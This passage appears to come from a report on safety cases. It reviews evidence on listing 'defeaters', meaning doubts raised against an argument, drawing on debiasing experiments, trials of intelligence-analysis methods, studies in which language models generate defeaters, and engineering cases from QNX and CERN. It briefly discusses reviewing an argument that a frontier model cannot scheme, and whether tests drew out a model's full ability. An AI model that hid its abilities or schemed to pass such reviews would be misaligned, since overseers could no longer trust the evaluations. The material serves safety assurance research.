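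To apply this to M, a reviewer would imagine that the same test set-up had produced 50 successes and ask whether the company would then have accepted the tools, the scoring and the target network as realistic. This takes a minute and requires no notation, which probably also explains why a specific question works better than a general request for care. The advantage of specific questions is the most useful lesson for people who write review procedures. But the students were judging a political question they cared about, and an independent reviewer may have no preferred answer to correct.

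Asking people for contrary reasons has also made their confidence more accurate. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general knowledge questions and state how likely they were to be right. People are usually overconfident on this task. Their confidence became more realistic when they wrote down a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote down a reason for it.

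In one study, listing counter-arguments also helped experts. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after mentioning a price that was too high or too low. The experts' valuations moved towards that price, but less so if the experimenters first asked for arguments against it. The experts were working in their own field, so the result is more relevant to safety reviewers than the student studies are. However, a price suggested by a stranger is a much simpler influence than a 300-page safety case written by people who want the reviewer's approval.

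Asking for too many reasons can have the opposite effect. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was predictable. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and learned how it ended. Thinking about how it could have ended differently is a standard remedy for the bias. But people who had to list ten such thoughts found it hard and then considered the actual outcome more inevitable. Apparently they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few good alternatives. In another experiment, furrowing the brow while listing thoughts, which makes a task feel harder, also increased the bias. Studies that manipulate facial muscles have a mixed replication record, so the experiment with ten thoughts is stronger evidence.

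A safety procedure that requires ten defeaters for every claim could therefore leave an author more confident in the claim, if the last six were hard to find. The risk is smaller when the author lists the doubts and someone else judges the answers, because that person didn't struggle to make the list. Nobody has tested this with safety cases either. Asking for the most serious doubts without setting a quota seems sensible.

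The experiment closest to Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe tested the "premortem", in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Working with 178 students, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) compared it with other ways of criticising a plan for a flu epidemic, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. But lower confidence is only an improvement if the plan was worse than the students had thought, and the experiment didn't test that.

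### Eliminating hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies teach a method that resembles eliminative argumentation more closely, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, designed it to reduce confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then counts only the inconsistent marks and judges the hypothesis with the fewest to be the most likely.

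The table can be useful. In M's case, it would show at a glance that the 50 failures are consistent both with a lack of ability and with poor tools.

Adding up only the inconsistent marks is harder to defend. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with marks from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A receives 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for five items of evidence, while hypothesis B receives 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B as more likely because A's four marks of 2 don't count towards the ranking.

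Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. A random half received ACH training and then used ACH on the task, while the other half worked however they liked. The analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as being under 40 or using social media, and which of these characteristics a detained man had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct answers.

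The analysts who used ACH were no more accurate than the others, and they may have made larger errors. Their probabilities were also less coherent, for example in not adding up to 100%. One reason may be that ACH has no place for the sizes of the tribes. Before considering any evidence, a person was nine times as likely to belong to the largest tribe as to the smallest. Statistical corrections did help, including averaging the estimates of several analysts. This is a modest argument for having several people judge a safety case independently, whatever notation the case uses.

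The analysts' behaviour during the task makes the result less clear-cut. Dhami et al. (2019) analysed the written work from this trial and found that 80% of the analysts without ACH training drew a similar table anyway, while most of those with the training ignored the instruction to use only inconsistent evidence. The trial therefore compared people who partly followed ACH with people who organised the evidence in much the same way. With 25 analysts in each group, it was also likely to detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

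Other trials have been no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction from ACH in either confirmation bias or serial-position effects, in which the order of the evidence affects the conclusion. Earlier, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues designed a more realistic experiment, objecting in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) that most research on the bias used abstract tasks with only a few items of evidence. In their results, published in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation bias among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. Samples in this field are often very small, and Whitesmith notes that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants.

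One trial also let people look for evidence, as a safety reviewer would. In an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students read about a suspect and chose questions to investigate further. One group learned ACH, while the other only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could confirm his guilt, and they ended with similar views of how likely he was to be guilty. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH used its table. The full method had no apparent advantage, but the experiment didn't include a control group without ACH or the information about bias, so it can't show whether a simple warning would be enough.

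Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, conclude that agencies should test such techniques in rigorous trials. They think the common defence, that an imperfect technique is better than nothing, is probably wrong. The same defence is tempting for defeaters, but it leaves out the time reviewers could have spent on other work.

Intelligence analysts and safety reviewers may have similar biases. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a book chapter reporting a meta-analysis, finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of judgement. The main difference is in the task. In most of these trials, the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the evidence, and measured whether people weighed them correctly. Reviewers of a safety case also have to think of the hypothesis that nobody supplied,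 such as the old email server in M's case. An ACH trial that finds no benefit is therefore stronger evidence against counting eliminated doubts than against searching for them.

### Layout, and relying on contrary evidence alone

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested ACH's table separately from the rest of the method. They gave 161 people at a British university, mostly students, tasks with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. In one task, someone who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while someone who gave weight to contrary evidence would choose B.

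Among people who saw the standard ACH table, 62% chose A, as did 67% of those who read the same information as text. When Dhami and colleagues turned the table around so that each hypothesis had a row, only 39% chose A. This may be because people could read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right before moving on to the next. The result comes from a single task and needs replication, but the difference is large enough that designers of safety case diagrams should probably test their layouts on reviewers.

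Dhami and colleagues then gave the standard table to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets with no special instruction in ACH. They inferred from the answers which evidence each person had relied on. They also varied how credible the evidence was and checked whether each person's conclusion changed accordingly.

| Evidence the analyst relied on | Share of analysts | Share of them who responded to credibility |
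| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting and contrary | 66% | 98% |
| Supporting only | 19% | 73% |
| Contrary only | 15% | 33% |

Most of the analysts did not show the confirmation bias that ACH is supposed to cure. Those who relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, were the least likely to notice when evidence became less credible. There were only nine of them. Nobody assigned them to that strategy, so people who are careless about credibility may just be more likely to choose it. The result is weak evidence for keeping a positive argument, as Assurance 2.0 does, and against the original form of eliminative argumentation.

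## Experiments with language models that write defeaters

Since 2023, several research groups have tried using large language models to generate the doubts that a safety reviewer would otherwise have to come up with alone.

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* made its proposal because eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant defeater. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk to software certification specialists, gives more practical reasons. Engineers have blind spots, and the work usually falls to the experienced ones. They also have to repeat it whenever the case changes, for example after a software update or a new regulation, and a single case can contain thousands of connected boxes. A model is fast and cheap enough to repeat the search every time.

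### From a fragment of a case to a list of doubts

The researchers turn a diagram of part of an existing safety case into text and ask a model to list defeaters for it. People then compare the output with defeaters that engineers had already written for the same part, or judge whether each suggestion is a reasonable doubt.

One fragment comes from a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its beam. The claim is that one part of the system will signal to another within 100 microseconds that the beam no longer has permission to run. The engineers' own defeaters include damage to the loop that carries the signal, slow transmission and a power failure in a controller.

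In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues wrote a prompt for this fragment and others. It described the elements of eliminative argumentation and the three kinds of defeater, including the "Unless" or "But" they start with. Some versions included an example, in which the claim "the light turns on" has the defeater "unless the bulb is defective". They instructed the model to go through the elements one at a time and decide whether each could have a defeater, and of which kind.

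### GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments

The same group had earlier quizzed the model on the notation. In Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, two researchers scored its answers to 22 questions from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the group compared to an A. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), object in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that the answers to such questions are in manuals available online. The quiz shows that the model could use the vocabulary, but not that it could find a weak step in an argument.

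The later test used eight fragments of the CERN case and one from a Canadian air traffic control system. Shahandashti and colleagues varied whether the prompt contained an example and whether it contained background about the system. They scored how similar the output was to the engineers' defeaters, and two assessors rated how reasonable it was.

| Prompt | Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | Similarity in meaning (−1 to 1) | Assessors' rating (1 = totally reasonable, 5 = unreasonable) |
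| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No example, no background | 0.57 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| One example, no background | 0.56 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| No example, with background | 0.39 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| One example, with background | 0.49 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The prompt that produced the most overlap in wording got the worst rating from the assessors, so the similarity scores are a poor guide to quality. Even the best rating, 2.94, only means "moderately reasonable". The group's paper accordingly calls the results relatively moderate, but the abstract of Shahandashti's (2024) master's thesis on the same tests, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, describes them as "effective proficiency", which the table does not support.

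Adding an example helped a lot, probably because it showed the model the form of answer expected. Adding background helped when there was no example and hurt when there was one, but with nine fragments this could easily be noise.

The comparison set was also unbalanced, since 16 of the 20 defeaters that the engineers had written for these fragments rebut a claim and only two undercut an inference. All three open doubts in M's case undercut an inference, so this test provides almost no evidence of how well a model finds doubts of that kind.

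### CoDefeater and its lists of known defeaters

In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter, Lutz and Cohen tested an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They compared its output with known defeaters, 103 for the CERN case and 20 for a case about a small drone's battery, and classed each known defeater as a complete match, a partial match or a miss. The model completely matched more than half of them and missed fewer than 15%.

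It also produced five feasible defeaters that were not on the lists. These are more useful to a reviewer than the matches, which the engineers had already thought of.

The model had trouble with implicit assumptions, and some of its suggestions were far-fetched. The first problem is more serious. A far-fetched doubt takes up some of a reviewer's time, but the steps that ordinary readers overlook often depend on unstated assumptions. For example, M's case depends on the testers having drawn out M's full ability. An author who left out that side claim would need a model that could notice it was missing.

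### How many suggestions were worth having

In the largest of these studies, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 171 defeaters for fragments of the CERN case and of an industrial case for adaptive cruise control. Each defeater described a problem, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

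Someone therefore had to read four suggestions, on average, to find a useful one. If judging a suggestion takes five minutes (an invented figure), the whole set takes about 14 hours, or 20 minutes for each useful doubt. That time is well spent if one of the 43 useful doubts revealed a flaw that would have caused an accident, but hard to justify if they were all minor. The percentage of useful suggestions doesn't show which was the case.

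According to Viger's talk, about 52% of the suggestions were concrete about what, where and why, and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. So the typical useless suggestion was intelligible and often specific, which means it takes longer to dismiss than nonsense.

In a separate user study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the tool's suggestions to their safety cases. They found the suggestions clear and easy to review, and especially useful as a check after a first pass of their own. The tool has since become part of Socrates, a program from the company Critical Systems Labs. Several of the company's staff worked on the research, and five of the seven people who published the CERN case in 2023 also co-wrote the 2024 study, so they know the case very well but are hardly neutral judges.

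The talk also reports that people alone found about 23% of the defeaters in the user study and the model alone found about 30%. If these are shares of the combined list, both found the other 47%, so people found 70% and the model found 77%. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish, then estimates the total at 0.70 × 0.77 / 0.47 ≈ 1.15 times the combined list, so people and model together would have missed about one defeater in eight. The real share missed is probably higher, because the method assumes two independent searches, whereas the practitioners were working with the tool, and some doubts are hard for everyone to find.

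### Experts who disagree about what a good defeater is

The reviewers in the 2024 study scored the what, where and why of each defeater as 0 (absent), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). For example, one defeater for the CERN case was that the argument relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. It scored 2 for what and where, and 1 for why.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared two reviewers' marks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. In the cruise control case, the reviewers gave the same mark for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), compared with the 57% expected by chance.

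This disagreement makes the 52% figure for concrete suggestions rather uncertain. It doesn't directly affect the 25% figure, which comes from the developers' own judgement, but other developers might well have confirmed a different quarter. The disagreement also affects how to read the matches in CoDefeater, since someone had to decide whether two differently worded doubts were the same.

Rohlinger and colleagues propose replacing the human marking with software. They trained classifiers on defeaters the reviewers agreed about and tested them mainly on defeaters the reviewers disagreed about. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 (the maximum is 1, and both missed items and false alarms lower the score) and conclude that the software reduces subjectivity.

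That conclusion is doubtful. The 0.84 seems to count a match with either reviewer, which is easier to get when the two disagree. The version described in the paper as best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately. That version gave the top mark for "why" to 86 of 92 defeaters, and a program that gave the top mark to everything would have matched at least one reviewer nearly every time. The finding about the human reviewers is the useful part of the paper.

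### What matching an expert's list measures

Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance cases, six of which proposed using models to generate defeaters. Their main objection to tests of matching is that a model may be reproducing its training data. Eight of the nine fragments in the GPT-4 Turbo test came from a paper published in 2023, and the model's training data also ran into 2023. Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that they had reformatted the fragments, so the model had never seen most of them in that form. Reformatting does not change the doubts, however. Even a model that had never seen the case could have learned from public documents about the accelerator how the system can fail.

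All three research groups used the CERN case, so their results are also less independent than they look. A model that had learned a lot about particle accelerators would do well in all three groups' experiments.

Even if memory played no part, the score would still measure how far the model agrees with the engineers who wrote the list. That list is incomplete, so a model gets no credit for a correct defeater the engineers missed. A model can also raise its score by writing more defeaters. If it wrote a thousand for every claim, it would match nearly all of the known ones, but its output would be useless. Studies that report the share of known defeaters matched therefore also need to report the number of false alarms.

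Many of the listed defeaters are ways for equipment to fail, such as a loss of power. Engineers normally look for these in a hazard analysis, before anyone writes the safety case. Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters is meant to add to that analysis or replace it, and whether it is as effective as whatever it replaces. A model that scores well on equipment failures may still miss a bad inference.

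A model that sees only fragments of a case can also miss doubts that come from comparing distant parts of it. In M's case, for example, a model given only the branch with the test runs could not have noticed that the change to sub-claim (a) affected those runs. Shahandashti and colleagues list the isolation of their fragments as a weakness of their study.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are all obsolete, so these 2024 scores are a poor guide to what a model could do now. Nobody seems to have published a replication with a 2026 model. Rerunning the old tests would also be less informative because newer models may have trained on the papers, the CERN case and the 171 published defeaters with their marks.

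*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an update, though it covers the broader task of reviewing a case. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to apply them to cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could detect and describe some problems, but they also invented some, and many of their comments were too generic to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

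They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. They did not measure the share of real flaws that a model finds or the number of false alarms per real flaw, so their results can't be compared with CoDefeater's to show progress.

A proper test would use unpublished safety cases with planted flaws, and would include some sound arguments to measure how many objections a model raises when there are no flaws to find. The 75% of suggestions that developers did not confirm in 2024 is the closest figure to a false alarm rate so far, but it is probably too high because an unconfirmed doubt may still be correct.

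None of these experiments used a safety case for a frontier AI model either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which two team members went through the argument element by element and listed its defeaters. Researchers could compare that list with the output of a model whose training data end before the review came out in April 2026. The list would still be incomplete, but the model could not have seen it in training.

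### Whether a false doubt is harmless

Viger argues that writing defeaters is a safe use of language models because an invented defeater creates only false doubt, which an engineer can investigate and dismiss. He contrasts this with an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automatic braking works at night. The model answers that it does, thanks to infrared sensors that the car doesn't have, and an engineer who believes this has false confidence.

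This is right about any single suggestion, but false doubts become a problem when there are many of them. A reviewer who has dismissed thirty in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, and that one may be important. Graydon and Lehman make the related point that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

Model-written doubts could also distort how both methods keep track of doubts. M's revised case had four of seven doubts answered. If a model added a hundred easy doubts and the company answered them all, the count would be 104|107, but the same three doubts would still be open. Under Assurance 2.0, one open doubt leaves the top-level claim unsupported, so a hundred unread suggestions would stall the whole case, and the people in charge would be tempted to clear them quickly.

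These problems suggest that people should write their own list first, then add only the model's suggestions that they can defend. The practitioners who found the tool useful after a first pass worked roughly this way. It also helps to record where each doubt came from. Gohar and colleagues' template for recording defeaters includes the background and expertise of every contributor, human or automated.

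A checklist may be a simpler way to give reviewers this help than a model. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models pick up common patterns of defeaters from text, people could compile those patterns into a checklist for reviewers. The general checklist in Porter, Votta and Basili's inspection experiment did not help, but a list of specific defeaters for, say, tests of AI ability would be closer to the scenarios that did help. Comparing such a list with a model's suggestions would be a fairly easy experiment.

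### When a model also drafts the case

Seven of the 14 works in Graydon and Lehman's survey proposed using models to write all or part of the safety argument itself. This would remove the protection Viger relies on, because an error like the imaginary infrared sensors would appear as a claim in support of safety and create false confidence.

If the model that drafted a safety argument also searched for defeaters, it would probably miss the same problems it had left out of the draft. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of omitting a serious problem. If an independent reviewer who would find such a problem 60% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. If the model would find its own omission only 10% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they don't exaggerate the difference if the model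 omitted the problem because nothing in its training pointed to it. A model from another company might do better, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

The engineers would also learn less. Writing a safety case forces someone to work out why the system should be safe, and many doubts come up in the process. Graydon and Lehman argue that this thinking is the hard part of assurance and that automation makes it more tempting to skip. An engineer who has only checked a model's draft against a model's list of objections may never have asked what could go wrong. If a company uses a model to write the draft, it should have people search for defeaters before they read the model's objections.

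## Reports from engineers who have used defeaters

Most knowledge about searching for defeaters on real projects comes from the engineers who have done it. Their reports cover full-size systems, whereas none of the experiments did.

### BlackBerry QNX's operating system

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for cars and other products in which a software failure could hurt people. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six assurance cases for the system, each as both a GSN diagram for the external auditors and a Bayesian network for its own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification the company added eliminative argumentation to the GSN diagram, so the engineer preparing the case had to argue that the system was unsafe and record every doubt.

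Hobbs reports that this uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately. For those that needed more time, it sent thirteen "concession requests" to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, QNX admitted that it did not yet comply with part of the safety standard and set out a plan to fix this.

Hobbs describes three of the problems. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of a static analysis whenever they submit a code change for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and a random audit supported this. In 2018 the safety engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when someone had not followed it. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, people did not always publish new results for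 the revised version. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

The second problem concerned a list of bugs that could affect safety, which QNX periodically sends to customers. The safety engineers considered whether the list might be incomplete, inaccurate or late, and found that QNX had not always sent it on schedule. The third concerned tests in which QNX deliberately introduces faults into the core of the operating system. The engineers could not rule out that these faults differed from the random errors that occur in the field, so they began making the tests more realistic.

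Hobbs concedes that an ordinary audit could have found all three. But six rounds of ordinary assurance had missed them, and a seventh would probably not have found twenty problems. If an ordinary review finds each hidden problem with a probability of 20%, a seventh review would find twenty only if about a hundred remained, and for a hundred to survive six reviews there must have been about 380 at the start. This reasoning fails if most of the problems were new since 2016, but Hobbs writes of problems that the earlier cases missed.

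Much of the benefit seems to have come from changing the question. Some programmers already knew about the missing analysis results and only needed someone to ask. Asking doesn't require a diagram, and Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiment didn't use one. The written record may also have helped by ensuring that somebody asked the question about every claim and followed up the answers, but the QNX account doesn't show how much each contributed.

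The account also leaves out the size of the argument, the number of defeaters and the hours spent. It does say that QNX no longer needed the Bayesian network, which saved a significant amount of work. None of the three examples is a fault in the operating system itself. Hobbs says the same kind of question also exposed design and implementation problems, but he doesn't describe any.

### The Large Hadron Collider's protection system

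The CERN case, which the language model experiments used as a test, has much better figures. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) presents the case, and *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) reports its cost and findings.

A single beam in the collider carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and would damage the machine if it strayed. The protection system uses about 4,000 monitors to detect lost particles and must remove the beams within 400 microseconds of a failure. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote the case from public documents. They spent two weeks reading and about seven writing, and then five other engineers reviewed the argument for two weeks. The result had 506 boxes, including 105 defeaters.

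The work took 91.9 workdays, including the time spent learning about the system, or a little under one day per defeater. Viger and colleagues call this negligible beside the roughly 200 million dollars the protection system cost, but almost any document would cost little compared with a particle accelerator. A manager deciding whether to use defeaters needs to know what another kind of review could have found in the same 92 days, and nobody tested that.

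The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts then checked the list.

| How the public documents dealt with the defeater | Before CERN's check | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise account of the doubt and the measures against it | 13 | 23 |
| Detailed account of the doubt, but the measures are less obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Some treatment of the risk, without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
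| No discussion of the scenario | 6 | 3 |
| Risk still unresolved | 9 | 7 |
| Doubt not relevant to the system | 3 | 1 |

The check showed that CERN's experts knew about 94 of the 105 defeaters and that the documents at least partly addressed them. This is unsurprising, because the team was reconstructing the reasoning behind a machine that had been running for years. The useful results were the other ten relevant defeaters, in the fourth and fifth rows. Millet and colleagues wrote that these ten expose unmitigated risks. Viger and colleagues make the weaker claim that the public documents did not detail them. CERN may have dealt with some of them in unpublished documents.

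Viger and colleagues also calculate two scores. Precision, the share of the team's defeaters that the experts accepted as relevant, was 102 out of 102. Recall, the share of all relevant defeaters that the team had identified, was 102 out of 108, or 94%. Both scores overstate how well the method worked. An expert could accept a defeater as relevant even if CERN had solved the problem long ago. Recall is inflated because the experts read the team's argument before adding to it, so they were likely to overlook the same defeaters. If the experts had written their own list first, the team could have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defeaters both lists missed.

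Of the six "missed" defeaters, three were already in the argument as claims, which the experts turned into defeaters. Two were doubts that the team had listed but wrongly dismissed as irrelevant. The only new one was the possibility that the monitoring system would not process the beam's energy correctly. The team was wrong about two of the three doubts it dismissed, though that is a tiny sample. The experts could correct these mistakes only because the dismissed doubts were still on the list.

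Defeaters also helped the team connect parts of the argument. The four authors each wrote the branch for one subsystem and met twice a week to compare them. One claim was that the beam-dumping equipment would safely absorb any stray particles. This holds for a beam of normal density, but the equipment cannot control density, so the team recorded an abnormal beam as a defeater and looked for a subsystem that prevents one. The team found UC3c, the doubt about whether M's test runs still supported the revised claim, by tracing a similar connection between branches.

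### Smaller reports from other industries

In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs described the firm's use of eliminative argumentation on seven software-intensive systems. According to Viger and colleagues, the largest of the seven cases had 513 boxes and the rest were smaller than CERN's. They cite this experience as showing that the method is easy to learn and helps people review uncertainties critically. Millet and colleagues add that a list of residual doubts helps explain risks to managers, regulators and customers. Seven projects is substantial experience, but these are the impressions of consultants who had chosen the method.

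Diemert and colleagues based the firm's much smaller air traffic control example on a system that Raytheon Canada built for the country's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software may show one aircraft's altitude for the other. The claim is that codes are unique except for a tolerable number of seconds. Two defeaters challenge this claim, one about aircraft that arrive with a code already in use and the other about misunderstandings between pilots and controllers.

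The answer to the first defeater is that the system detects duplicates and resolves them in time. Software tests, simulations and past flight data support the claim that it detects them. The simulations have two defeaters of their own. The models may not match the real system, and the scenarios may be too narrow. Diemert and colleagues leave the doubt about the models unanswered. They have evidence that the scenarios came from real operations, but not yet the analysis showing that the scenarios cover the known hazards.

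Their rules therefore give only low confidence that the scenarios are broad enough, so the doubt about arriving aircraft, higher in the tree, also remains unresolved. The example was not meant to find flaws in the real system, and it revealed none. It shows that a record of open doubts can serve as a work plan, because it lists the missing analysis and the claim that depends on it.

Adelard used defeaters to review arguments that had not yet been applied to a particular system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates are for autonomous systems that use machine learning, and cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors and later changes to the system. Adelard presented parts of them at two "defeater workshops". People from the laboratory and the Ministry of Defence attended,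 along with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

The templates list likely doubts, such as insufficient test coverage or author bias, and the argument gains new claims and evidence as its author answers them. Later authors can build on this work. Since the templates describe a general kind of system, they can't show whether the listed doubts would reveal a flaw in a real one.

### How many practitioners use defeaters

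Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, mostly in North America, about how they judged whether to believe a case. The interviewees had 16 years of experience in assurance on average, and their most common industries were cars, aviation and defence.

| Method | People who had used it (of 19) |
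| --- | --- |
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Step-by-step questioning of each inference | 5 |
| Numerical confidence methods | 2 |

The 63% figure (12 out of 19) is probably too high for the profession as a whole, because the interviewers recruited through their own professional networks and Diemert works for a firm that uses eliminative argumentation. But the questions were open-ended, so some people may have used defeaters and forgotten to mention them. Even a random sample of this size would only place the true share between about 41% and 81%.

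One interviewee said that the method had revealed about 25 problems that the product's earlier safety cases had missed. Published reports may already cover this project, so it should not count as a separate success.

People who had used defeaters generally found them valuable but described three difficulties. The first is knowing when to stop looking for them, because the search has no completeness guidelines like those of failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. The CERN team tracked how quickly it was adding new defeaters, but used this to judge when it understood the system well enough to ask CERN's experts probing questions.

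The second difficulty is deciding whether to keep a defeater once someone has answered it. Some interviewees thought the history of a solved problem increases confidence in the case. Others worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would criticise a case full of doubts. The CERN team's wrongly dismissed doubts are a reason to keep every defeater, and Assurance 2.0 has an option to hide the answered ones, so unfamiliar readers would not have to see them.

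The third is that engineers can reword almost any claim as a defeater. They can write "the valve opens at full pressure" or "unless the valve fails to open at full pressure" and attach the same test report to either. Several such changes would make a case seem to have survived a lot of criticism, even though nobody had thought of a new problem.

The interviewers asked what keeps people from using confidence methods in general, so the answers don't explain why the other seven had not mentioned defeaters. Still, the two most common obstacles clearly apply to defeaters. Thirteen people mentioned the extra work, which is hard to justify to managers with a schedule to keep, and twelve mentioned inadequate guidance. Seven mentioned poor safety culture, including companies that avoid assessing their safety case because the results might be unwelcome and create more work. Ten engineers at Swedish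 car companies had already raised the concern about extra work in 2008, about safety cases as a whole.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) gives some background on why extra boxes are unwelcome. The nine people interviewed, including two software developers and two assessors from a US federal agency, rated navigating large cases as the biggest challenge. In the CERN case, a fifth of the boxes were defeaters, and many others existed only to answer them. Without mentioning defeaters, some of the nine also worried that a manufacturer could leave out inconvenient aspects of safety, and seven recommended a stronger analysis that involves more people, such as external reviewers.

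### Doubts that make a case look better

A company can also abuse the record of doubts. Gohar and colleagues warn of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look thoroughly tested without testing it much. M's developer could add "unless the test computer lost power during the runs" and "unless someone deleted a log file", refute both easily, and leave the doubt about poor tools open or off the list. Gohar and colleagues use "defeater hacking" for the wider practice of leaving out, misclassifying or selecting defeaters to make a case seem robust.

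Their 2026 review of the literature found other faults in current records. Some defeaters are so vague that they amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Authors often don't explain why they raised or dismissed a doubt, or how they found it, so a later reviewer can't tell whether they searched systematically. Nobody can test a doubt if the record omits the conditions in which it applies. Authors also lose the arguments they rejected, which can be as informative as the ones they kept.

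Gohar and colleagues turned these complaints into 16 criteria and designed a form, the Defeater Card, to meet them. Each card records the what, why, who, when, where and how of one defeater. Their main example comes from a safety case for a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone combines data from radar, cameras and the signals that aircraft broadcast.

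| Part of the card | What the author fills in | Entry for the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | Identifier, label, type, version, date, status | Type "evidence validity", March 2025, open |
| What? | Claim or evidence under attack, description, source | The drone may not detect all hazards reliably, because it switches between "avoid" and "ignore" when its sensors disagree; source: simulated trials and test flights |
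| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | The argument relies on the sensors backing each other up, but combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their shared errors; moderate to high severity |
| Who? | Automated tools, people's expertise | No tools; experts in safety, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase | Glare or partial cloud; 15% of 100 test missions; operational testing |
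| Where? | Component, operating conditions | Software that combines the sensor data; daytime flights in mixed visibility |
| How? | Mitigation, its reliability, its limits, remaining risk | Keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun; some drones can't do this; the drone may still miss an aircraft |

The card gives a reviewer much more information than a single box in a diagram. Its fuller description attributes the defeater to glare, radar clutter and partly hidden objects. The mitigation addresses only glare, so most of the doubt remains. A reviewer can see this quickly by reading the first and last questions together, and the card correctly marks the defeater as open.

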